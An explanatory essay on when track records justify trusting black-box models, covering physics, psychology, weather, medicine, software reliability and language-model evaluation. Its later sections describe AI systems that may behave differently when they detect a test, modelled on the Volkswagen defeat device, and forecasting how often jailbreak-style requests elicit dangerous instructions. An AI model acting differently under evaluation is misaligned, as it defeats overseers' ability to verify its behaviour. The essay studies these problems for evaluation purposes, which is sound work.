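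The two challenges reverse part of the original result. A transformer can learn to represent gravitational force from orbits alone, and failing the fine-tuning test does not rule out that it has. But recovering the force from the network's activations with a linear formula shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it to predict. Vafa and colleagues measured whether training on orbits helped the network with a related task, and on their test it didn't. That failure would matter to someone who wants to reuse a network for a new purpose, even if the force was in its activations all along.

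### Centaur and the psychology laboratory

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in experiments. Binz and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025).

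The researchers mainly tested Centaur on participants whose choices they had kept out of the training data. It predicted these choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. Its average score was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models, where the score is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's actual choice. That is equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent instead of 57.

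Binz and colleagues also changed the experiments. One replaced the spaceships in a game from the fine-tuning data with magic carpets but kept the game's structure. Another gave people three options, where similar experiments in the fine-tuning data had offered two. A third tested logical reasoning, which the fine-tuning data did not cover. Centaur again predicted better than the original Llama. These experiments go beyond testing on new people, and the last comes close to a new task, although Llama's original training presumably included a great deal of text about logic.

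Critics reply that Centaur matches behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, tested it outside the human range. People can usually repeat about seven digits from memory, but Centaur could recall as many as 256. A model of human memory should fail at roughly the same point as people do. In a reaction-time test, Centaur could produce responses of one millisecond, far faster than any person can react. Training on people's successes and failures within the normal range had not given it their limitations.

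Wei Liu and Nai Ding came closer to an intervention by removing the instructions from several of the experiments or replacing them with misleading ones. People usually behave differently when their instructions change. Centaur's predictions generally became less accurate, but in some experiments they still matched the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. So Centaur had probably learned some of the patterns in people's answers without connecting them to the questions.

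In their *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step, and they give an example. People had to choose the better of two products from the ratings of experts who differed in reliability. The researchers used a language model to generate a hypothesis, which was that people count the favourable ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In many of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that combines the two considerations predicted about as well as Centaur and is simple enough to write down.

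This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Centaur is useless to psychology. It shows how a black box that explains nothing can still reveal that a theory is missing something. It doesn't address the evidence about digits and instructions, which concerns whether Centaur can stand in for people in an experiment nobody has run.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting has very good explanatory models. Conventional forecasts come from programs that solve the equations of motion and heat for the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another. They still depend partly on physics, because their training data usually come from a conventional model that fills in the gaps between observations.

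Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested such a model on more extreme values. They trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, including one with all the data and one without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above (sustained winds of at least 111 miles an hour). They then tested both on Category 5 storms (at least 157 miles an hour) from 2018 to 2023.

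The two versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, so a standard test would not have distinguished them. But the version trained without strong storms underestimated the strength of the Category 5 storms. The equations in a conventional model apply to strong and weak storms alike, so it can forecast a Category 5 storm without a record of past ones.

Other versions were trained without the strong storms of only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They still showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, evidently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

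Newer AI models have had similar trouble with record-breaking weather. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with the leading European conventional model. The conventional model predicted record heat, cold and wind better at almost every forecasting range. The AI models tended to predict temperatures that were too mild, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more.

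Results from the 2026 hurricane season, however, seem to favour black boxes. Michael Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September, a Google DeepMind model had predicted the paths of storms better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about as well. The official forecasts are a demanding standard, because forecasters can consult both conventional and AI models. AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

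These results do not contradict the test with the missing storms, because most storms in a new season resemble earlier ones. When DeepMind introduced its cyclone model in 2025, it said the training data included nearly 5,000 past cyclones, so the model had plenty of strong storms to learn from. A season's average could also hide a serious failure on a single unprecedented storm. To find out whether the newer model extrapolates better than FourCastNet, someone would have to retrain it without the strongest storms.

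A forecaster who refused to use DeepMind's model because it doesn't solve the equations of the atmosphere would predict the paths of most storms less accurately. But for a storm stronger than any on record, forecasters would have good reason to give the conventional models more weight.

### Interventions, and the limits of the claim

None of the storm tests involved an intervention, and an intervention can make even a forecaster with perfect records fail. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example of two force laws that produce exactly the same orbit. The pull on an object at distance r is 1/r² under the first, as in Newton's law, and r under the second, as with a spring. Both pulls equal 1 at a distance of 1, so an object circling there at the right speed will do so for ever under either law. A recording of that orbit, however long or accurate, therefore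 can't show which law is true.

But suppose an experimenter releases the object from rest at a distance of 2. The pull is now ¼ under the first law and 2 under the second, so after 0.4 units of time the object is at a distance of about 1.98 or 1.84, respectively. If a single measurement is too imprecise to separate these, the experimenter can repeat the release and average the results.

The circular orbit is another case of underdetermination, which affects explanations as much as black boxes. A physicist who had seen only that orbit could propose the spring law, describe a mechanism for it and still be wrong about the release. Predicting an intervention reliably requires either the right explanation or data from similar interventions.

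The evidence from real interventions is thinner, but it mostly favours explanatory models or at least shows black boxes performing poorly. Andrews and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gechter and co-authors on programmes that pay poor families if they meet certain conditions. In that study, economic models were a better guide than black boxes to which policy to adopt in a new setting. In biology, *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reports that large networks trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells don't yet beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a cell. This counts against the networks but doesn't show that explanatory models predict better, since the simpler methods are not necessarily explanatory.

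The claim that only explanations extrapolate therefore fails for new samples, including new people, new solar systems and a new hurricane season. It also fails for some larger changes, such as a Category 5 storm in a region where the training data contained none. The claim is better supported for interventions and for values beyond the whole training range, although even there the successful model may be an as-if hypothesis like expected utility theory. Forecasters can sometimes avoid having to extrapolate by retraining their models. *Predictive economics* (Pereira, 2025) notes that machine-learning forecasts adapted faster than traditional ones during the Covid-19 shock, but can still become less accurate when the structure of the economy changes.

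Critics also say that black boxes fail without warning. Andrews and colleagues found a partial exception. They tried to predict how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory, using only facts about the gambles in the two samples, such as the average prize and the spread of the probabilities. A second random forest, with no model of how people think about risk, predicted this fairly well, with a mean squared error of 0.76 against 2.57 for always guessing the same figure. But it was trained on hundreds of earlier transfers with known results, and someone using a black box in a new setting for the first time has no such record.

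## When is a good track record enough?

A good track record is enough when new cases will resemble the old ones and the people who rely on it can tolerate failures that the record was too short to reveal. Hurricane forecasting nearly meets both conditions, since most storms resemble earlier ones and forecasters can check a black-box model against conventional models. The software that flies an airliner does not meet the second condition.

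### Two cultures in statistics

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, made the best-known case for black boxes among statisticians. He pictured nature itself as a black box that turns inputs x into outputs y, and divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the data modelling culture assume a particular process inside the box, such as

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + random noise

Statisticians in the data modelling culture estimate b₀, b₁ and b₂ from data and draw conclusions about nature from them. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process that generates the data as unknown and look for any function of x that predicts y well on cases they have set aside. Breiman estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2 per cent to the second.

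Breiman had joined the 2 per cent while working as a consultant. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which of thousands of compounds contained chlorine, without paying a chemist to study each one. It had their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments that a compound splits into. Breiman fitted a decision tree to 25,000 compounds of known structure and tested it on 5,000 others. It was right 95 per cent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?" The tree did rely partly on theory, because Breiman had researched how chlorine shows up in a spectrum and used this to write the 1,500 yes-or-no questions available to the tree.

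Breiman's main argument was that conclusions from a data model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's. One statistician fitted an equation like the one above, with 25 explanatory variables, to university salaries and found that gender had a statistically significant effect. Readers accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although the result meant little unless salaries followed such an equation.

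In a reply printed with the article, the statistician David Cox conceded that a black box is sometimes better if the new situations are very similar to those in the data, as in flood warnings and short-term economic forecasts. But people often want predictions for different conditions. Cox's examples were the future course of variant CJD (the human form of mad cow disease) in Britain and the effect on American cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by 10 per cent. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

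In 2010 the statistician Galit Shmueli argued that explaining and predicting are separate aims that call for different models. As Pereira summarises the argument, people who confuse the two may do badly at both. Pereira's "predictive economics" builds on Friedman, Breiman and Shmueli, and treats accurate prediction on new data as a legitimate aim in itself. Tax authorities, for example, already use machine learning to pick out likely evaders. Pereira wants predictive economics to complement research on causes, and accepts that the Lucas critique still applies. Taxpayers, for instance, may change what they declare once they learn what the authorities look for.

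### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions need only a prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an official who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. This official needs to know only how likely rain is. Another official, facing a drought, must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and so needs to know whether rain dances cause rain.

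Let X be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is the direct value of the decision, which depends on Y because an umbrella is useful only if it rains. The product in brackets is the value of changing Y. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X = 0 and the official needs only a good forecast. A rain dance has no direct value, so ∂π/∂X = 0 and its value depends entirely on whether dancing causes rain.

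The main example in the paper is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who will die within a year gains little from it. Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, of whom 4.2 per cent died between one and 12 months after surgery. They fitted a model to two thirds of the patients, using 3,305 variables from insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Of the 1 per cent that it rated riskiest, 44 per cent died in that period according to the paper's table, though the text gives 56 per cent. In a simulation, they reassigned the operations of the riskiest 10 per cent to eligible patients at lower risk. This avoided about 10,500 futile operations, but postponed about 38,500 for people who would have lived.

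A surgeon can use these predictions without knowing why the patients die. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. Including those deaths would have required estimating how surgery affects survival, as well as predicting who will die.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024), Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They describe each one as a "free lunch", but they recommend more research and careful evaluation, not necessarily wider use.

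### The asthma patients

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the project in a 2015 paper. A neural network predicted best, but a simpler program trained on the same records produced the strange rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it that nobody would notice.

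Some invented figures show the danger:

P(death | asthma, intensive care) = 5%

P(death | no asthma, ordinary care) = 10%

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 25%

The records would show the 5 and 10 per cent death rates but not the 25 per cent rate, which is the one that matters when deciding whether to send an asthma patient home. Data on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the rule. A hospital that acted on a prediction of who would die would have changed the outcome, so this was not an umbrella problem, although it looked like one.

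The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more care. But someone has to notice when a model's use no longer matches the question it was trained to answer. The researchers noticed because they could read the rule and knew some medicine, not because the predictions had gone wrong.

A black box can also predict a disease well from information unrelated to it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes how a network might sort scans into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information accidentally included in the images. Its accuracy at another hospital would then depend on that hospital's images containing the same information.

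### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies mood. Defenders of black boxes in medicine argue that algorithms should be accepted on the same basis. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, quoted by the philosopher Mayo in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists disagree about how it works, but many randomised trials have found it safe and effective.

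Doctors have harmed patients by relying on plausible mechanisms. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because their theory of how the cancer spreads implied that taking more tissue would prevent it from returning. Trials eventually found that smaller operations worked just as well. In the 1990s, researchers expected beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a trial early because those who took it with vitamin A were getting more lung cancer.

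The analogy holds for algorithms that have been through similar trials, but not for those that have only predicted old records accurately. A randomised trial is an intervention, so it shows what happens when doctors give the drug. A test on old records shows only whether the algorithm can predict what happened under past care. The asthma rule would have passed such a test, but a trial of sending these patients home would have exposed the rule's flaw.

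The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave a more general defence in 2018, which they call computational reliabilism, for computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. Paul Humphreys, whom Ratti quotes, defines a process as opaque to people if their nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still be justified in trusting an opaque simulation if it is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. In the same way, a person with good eyesight can know there is a cup on the table without knowing how eyes work.

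Computational reliabilism relies on four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and agrees with measurements, and that its results survive changes to its assumptions. They can also look at the past successes and failures of similar simulations, and draw on expert knowledge. Only the history of successes and failures is a track record in the ordinary sense. Much of the other evidence requires someone to understand the equations or the assumptions, even if nobody can follow the whole calculation. A neural network that solves no known equations has less of this evidence, so computational reliabilism gives less support to relying on a track record alone than it seems to.

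Federica Russo and Jon Williamson defended a stricter standard in 2007. Under the Russo–Williamson thesis, establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both statistical evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Knowledge of the mechanism can help rule out a common cause as the source of a correlation. Statistics can reveal when a real mechanism has little overall effect because another one cancels it.

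The case of Ignaz Semmelweis shows the harm this standard can do. In 1847 he made the doctors on his maternity ward in Vienna wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate fell from about 11 per cent in 1846 to about 1 per cent in 1848. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because they knew of no mechanism for it, and women elsewhere kept dying. The thesis therefore describes fairly well how doctors came to agree, but a hospital would have been wrong to follow it in 1848.

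Critics of the thesis add that a good randomised trial can establish a cause without separate evidence of a mechanism. Its defenders reply that they ask only for evidence that some mechanism exists, not for its details, and that a good trial can provide that evidence. Aspirin then meets the standard, and so could an algorithm that has been tested in a trial, but not one that has only predicted old records.

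### Outcome reasoning and its conditions

In *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, Rodu and Baiocchi (2020) set out conditions for relying on results alone. They use "outcome reasoning" to mean judging an algorithm by comparing its predictions with what happened. In "model reasoning", people examine how the algorithm gets from inputs to outputs and ask whether this fits what they know.

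Outcome reasoning became common through competitions such as the Netflix Prize, where entrants work on the same data and the organisers score the entries on data they kept back. The result shows which entry did best on those data, but not how it will do on next year's customers. A bad entry also does little harm, because its author can try again. Rodu and Baiocchi therefore ask whether a real problem is enough like a competition for outcome reasoning to suffice.

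| Condition | What it requires | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | People can compare the predictions with what happened | A court jails everyone the algorithm rates as likely to reoffend, so it never learns who would not have |
| Adaptability | They can correct the algorithm in time for the correction to help | Voters' priorities change between one presidential election and the next |
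| Resilience | They can bear the cost of the errors as these add up | A family cannot absorb the trading losses that a large firm could |
| Agnosis | They can accept an algorithm that may conflict with their beliefs, including moral ones | A court has to explain to a defendant why it is jailing them |

Film recommendations usually meet all four conditions. In other cases, whether a good track record is enough depends on who is relying on it. A hospital administrator who uses an algorithm to sort patients with mild symptoms can follow thousands of them and correct its mistakes, but an individual patient gets only one prediction, and a correction would come too late to help them.

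Rodu and Baiocchi also require less checking when less is at stake. The Pew Research Center hand-labelled about 500 of 44,792 Facebook posts by members of Congress, according to whether they concerned sexual assault, and had an algorithm label the rest. The researchers checked only a handful of the algorithm's labels. Strictly speaking, the study failed the measurement condition, but Rodu and Baiocchi find it acceptable because mistakes would have done little damage. They would want more checking if millions of dollars depended on the result.

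Outcome reasoning works by finding errors after an algorithm is in use. That is too late if a single error could cause a disaster, and the conditions for using it don't resolve this difficulty.

### Severe tests

For such cases, people need tests that can find faults in advance. Mayo argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if it would probably have failed the test if it were false. For example, if a method could not have detected bias in a model, finding none is not evidence that the model is fair.

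Mayo applies this idea to a dispute over "explainable AI", the practice of building a second, simpler model to imitate a black box. The simpler model might indicate that a student rated unready for graduate school would have been rated ready with a higher test score. Boris Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold" because they may not be the real reasons for the prediction. Babic and colleagues prefer clinical trials for high-risk medical uses. Cynthia Rudin wants people to make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand from the start.

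Mayo takes no side, though she supports trials where they are feasible. She proposes "probative AI", meaning methods that probe both the black box and any explanation of it, and help people contest its decisions. She allows that explanation tools may be useful if they can reveal a fault. She also warns against taking success rates at face value. If a machine succeeds in 90 per cent of operations and a doctor in 80 per cent, the doctor may have had patients who were harder to treat.

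### What 10,000 clean tests show

How severe a test is also depends on the strength of the claim, and for a run of tests without a failure one can work this out exactly. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time, whatever happened before. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5 per cent:

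(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could have a true failure rate far below three in 10,000, or even zero, but the tests don't show that it does. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would then fail about 10,000 times in a billion uses. In Mayo's terms, the tests are severe for the claim that the system fails less than three times in 10,000 uses, but they hardly test the claim that it fails less than once in 100,000. An evaluator would need about three billion tests without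 a failure to bring the upper bound down to one failure in a billion uses.

All of this assumes that each test is an independent draw from the same mix of requests that the system will meet in use, and that the evaluator recognises every failure. Ten thousand rewordings of one question may reveal little more than a few would. People who search for weaknesses will send requests that ordinary users don't, and if a system behaves differently when it detects a test, the tests don't resemble use at all.

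### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this problem long before chatbots, because aviation rules required some equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to such a standard. If the probability of failure on a 10-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years of testing one copy. Testing 10 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought the cost would rarely allow more than 10 copies.

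Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the way reliability improves as they remove bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

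Treating software as more than a black box doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Designers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and decide each output by a vote among the versions. But the calculated reliability depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no practical experiment could establish that independence at such low failure rates.

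Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they find their basic message still valid. Faster computers let engineers simulate far more tests, but engineers then have to ask whether they can trust the simulation and the program that checks the results. Littlewood and Strigini also correct readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

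They now put more weight on the probability that a program has no faults at all, for which good design and mathematical proof can provide evidence. Suppose that engineers who have inspected a program are 90 per cent sure that it has no dangerous fault, and that with a fault it would fail once in 100,000 uses. After 10,000 clean tests,

P(no fault | clean tests) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.905) ≈ 91%

The figure 0.905 is the probability that a faulty program would pass every test. Almost all the engineers' confidence comes from the inspection, so it matters whether their 90 per cent was justified. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false.

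### Forecasting rare behaviours

Evaluators can learn more from each test if they measure how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers vary at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request most of the time but occasionally comply. They call the probability that a request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. Two requests may both produce no harm in a single test, even though one has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 and the other of one in a billion.

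Jones and colleagues take the 10 highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of requests and extrapolate to a larger set. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under their rule, each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in size by the same factor. Suppose that the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the rule, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests.

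| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1.7% (forecast) |

In this invented case, all 1,000 measured requests would probably pass if each were tested once, but a deployment with 100,000 requests would probably include one that succeeds about once in 60 attempts.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, the forecasts came within a factor of 10 of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings, the method's forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole set of requests. Underestimates are more dangerous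 than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The overall risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. If each of a million requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there will be about 10 harmful answers on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key term from the instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

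The method only partly solves the problem of the billion uses. Going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses is a 100,000-fold extrapolation, and the researchers checked their forecasts over at most a 1,000-fold one. They expect the pattern to continue further, but it comes without an explanation of why particular requests get through. They also assumed that the tests and the later requests come from the same source, and did not study distribution shift. A developer can make this assumption more plausible by drawing test requests from recent use or a small trial release, but neither will include a kind of attack that someone invents afterwards.

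## Can two systems pass the same tests and still differ inside?

Two systems can pass all the same tests and still differ inside. Someone who cares only about behaviour can ignore the difference if the systems would also behave alike everywhere else, but a finite set of tests doesn't show that they would. Philosophers first debated this problem using an imaginary machine. It is now a practical problem, because an AI system may behave differently when it detects signs that someone is testing it.

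### Turing's test and Block's table

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of behaviour. He thought that answering the original question from the ordinary meanings of its words would turn it into an opinion poll. In his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms and tries to tell which is which. Turing accepted that a machine might fail because it thinks differently from a person, so he would draw a conclusion only if a machine passed.

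In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that passing a behavioural test is not enough. He first addressed one weakness of such tests, that judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a stricter standard that doesn't depend on a judge, the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a person might type.

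Block then described a machine that meets this standard. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which the second person's replies are sensible. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

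Block claimed only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour, looking it up, doesn't count as intelligence. He would still call Martians intelligent if they talked and behaved just as we do but processed information differently.

### How big the table would have to be

Suppose that a conversation runs to 1,000 words and that the speakers choose from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible strings is

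10,000^1,000 = (10⁴)^1,000 = 10^4,000

Most of these strings are nonsense, but leaving them out still leaves a huge number. By a standard estimate, English carries about five bits of information per word, as if the speaker chose each word from 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ones. That gives 32^1,000, or about 10^1,505, conversations. Block's rough figure for an hour-long test was 10^1,500. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

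Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer in a dispute about a definition. But an evaluator wants to know what is probably inside a real machine that has passed the tests, and the size of the table matters a great deal to that question.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, used the size of the table to defend Turing's test. His argument begins with random sampling. Suppose that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it could reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge picks k conversations at random, and the machine replies sensibly in at least three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the general capacity would do this well is less than

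e^(−k/16)

The chance of this is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and about one in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly handle a large share of the conversations the judge never tried. If it works by looking up answers, it must have stored answers for that share.

Shieber then asked how much anything could store. Physicists' estimates put the capacity of the universe at roughly 10^120 bits, which he generously rounded up to 10^200. A table of that size could cover conversations of at most

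log₂(10^200) ≈ 670 bits

or about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, a conversation of about 800 words would be enough. In the later paper *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also allowed for the time that signals take to cross such a large store. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the resulting limit at a few seconds.

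The same formula gives a much lower limit for a real language model. A model with a trillion 16-bit numbers stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 44, so a table of whole conversations that size would run out after about nine words. The model's behaviour and its limited size are together very strong evidence that it is not using Block's table.

Shieber's calculation is evidence only against a complete table of stored conversations. Block suggested that a smaller hybrid, with some stored conversations and some tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop paying attention. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) objects that the argument has to be about a complete table, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That is reasonable, since nobody has shown that the tricks would work. But Shieber's calculation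 doesn't rule them out, and he did not claim to have proved that any system that passes the test is intelligent.

Shieber's argument also requires the judge to choose questions at random and keep them secret. If the judge stays on topics that the programmers prepared for, the conversation will look just as good to an outsider but show very little. Someone who reads a published transcript can't check how the questions were chosen, so the transcript is weaker evidence for them than the conversation was for the judge. A high score on public test questions has the same weakness if the developer may have trained the system on them.

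### Exams made for people

An AI system may pass an exam without having memorised the answers and still lack the understanding that a pass would show in a person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why exams work for people. A teacher can't check every way a student might use an idea, but people misunderstand ideas in only a few ways, and a good exam tests for each one. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get the definition wrong. A student who gets it right can probably also recognise a haiku and write one.

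In the formal version, f(x) is the verdict that someone's understanding of an idea gives on case x, and f* is the correct understanding. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every way f in which people understand the idea,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

A well-chosen set of questions can show that a person understands an idea, because no human misunderstanding of it would produce all the right answers. A language model might misunderstand the idea in a way that no person does, answer every question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. Human exams are therefore valid for machines only if machines misunderstand ideas in the same ways people do.

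The researchers asked seven models to define 32 ideas from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 per cent of the definitions were right. After defining an idea correctly, the models still failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and about as often when asked to edit one. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it said the words did not rhyme.

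These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates are out of date. The comparison with people is also weaker than it could be, because the researchers relied mainly on examples of the models' mistakes to argue that people who understood the ideas would not make them. Plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one. The argument about exams, however, doesn't depend on the error rates. A model that gets 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 per cent on other questions from the same source. An evaluator needs a further reason to think that the model's mistakes resemble a person's before concluding anything about its work as a doctor or a lawyer.

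### Tests that a system can recognise

Some systems behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would never have exposed this, but researchers found the excess by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

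*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a general account of this problem for AI systems. An evaluation regime, E, is a fixed way of testing, such as a set of questions with scoring rules, and covers a finite set of interactions. A hypothesis, θ, specifies how the system would behave in every possible interaction, including those outside E. This behaviour can depend on a signal, z, which is anything the system can observe that tends to differ between tests and ordinary use.

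Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on such a signal. The term usually means that a system recognises it is probably being tested, but this broader definition also covers a system that has merely come to depend on the layout of test questions. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes this kind of fragility from a strategic change of behaviour, although the two can look identical in the test results.

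Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under E if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees only behaviour, and only in a finite set of interactions.
2. The system is complex enough for its behaviour to depend on the signal.
3. At least two hypotheses agree on every interaction in the tests and disagree on some interaction outside them.

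It follows that no test within E can tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof is short. For a single exchange, in which the evaluator sends the message o and the system does a, the probability of the record is

P(o, a) = P(o) × Σ P(z | E) × π(a | o, z)

where the sum runs over the possible signals and π is the probability of the action under the hypothesis. Only π differs from one hypothesis to another, and by the third assumption it is the same for both throughout the tests. So the probability of every record is the same too, however many records the evaluator collects.

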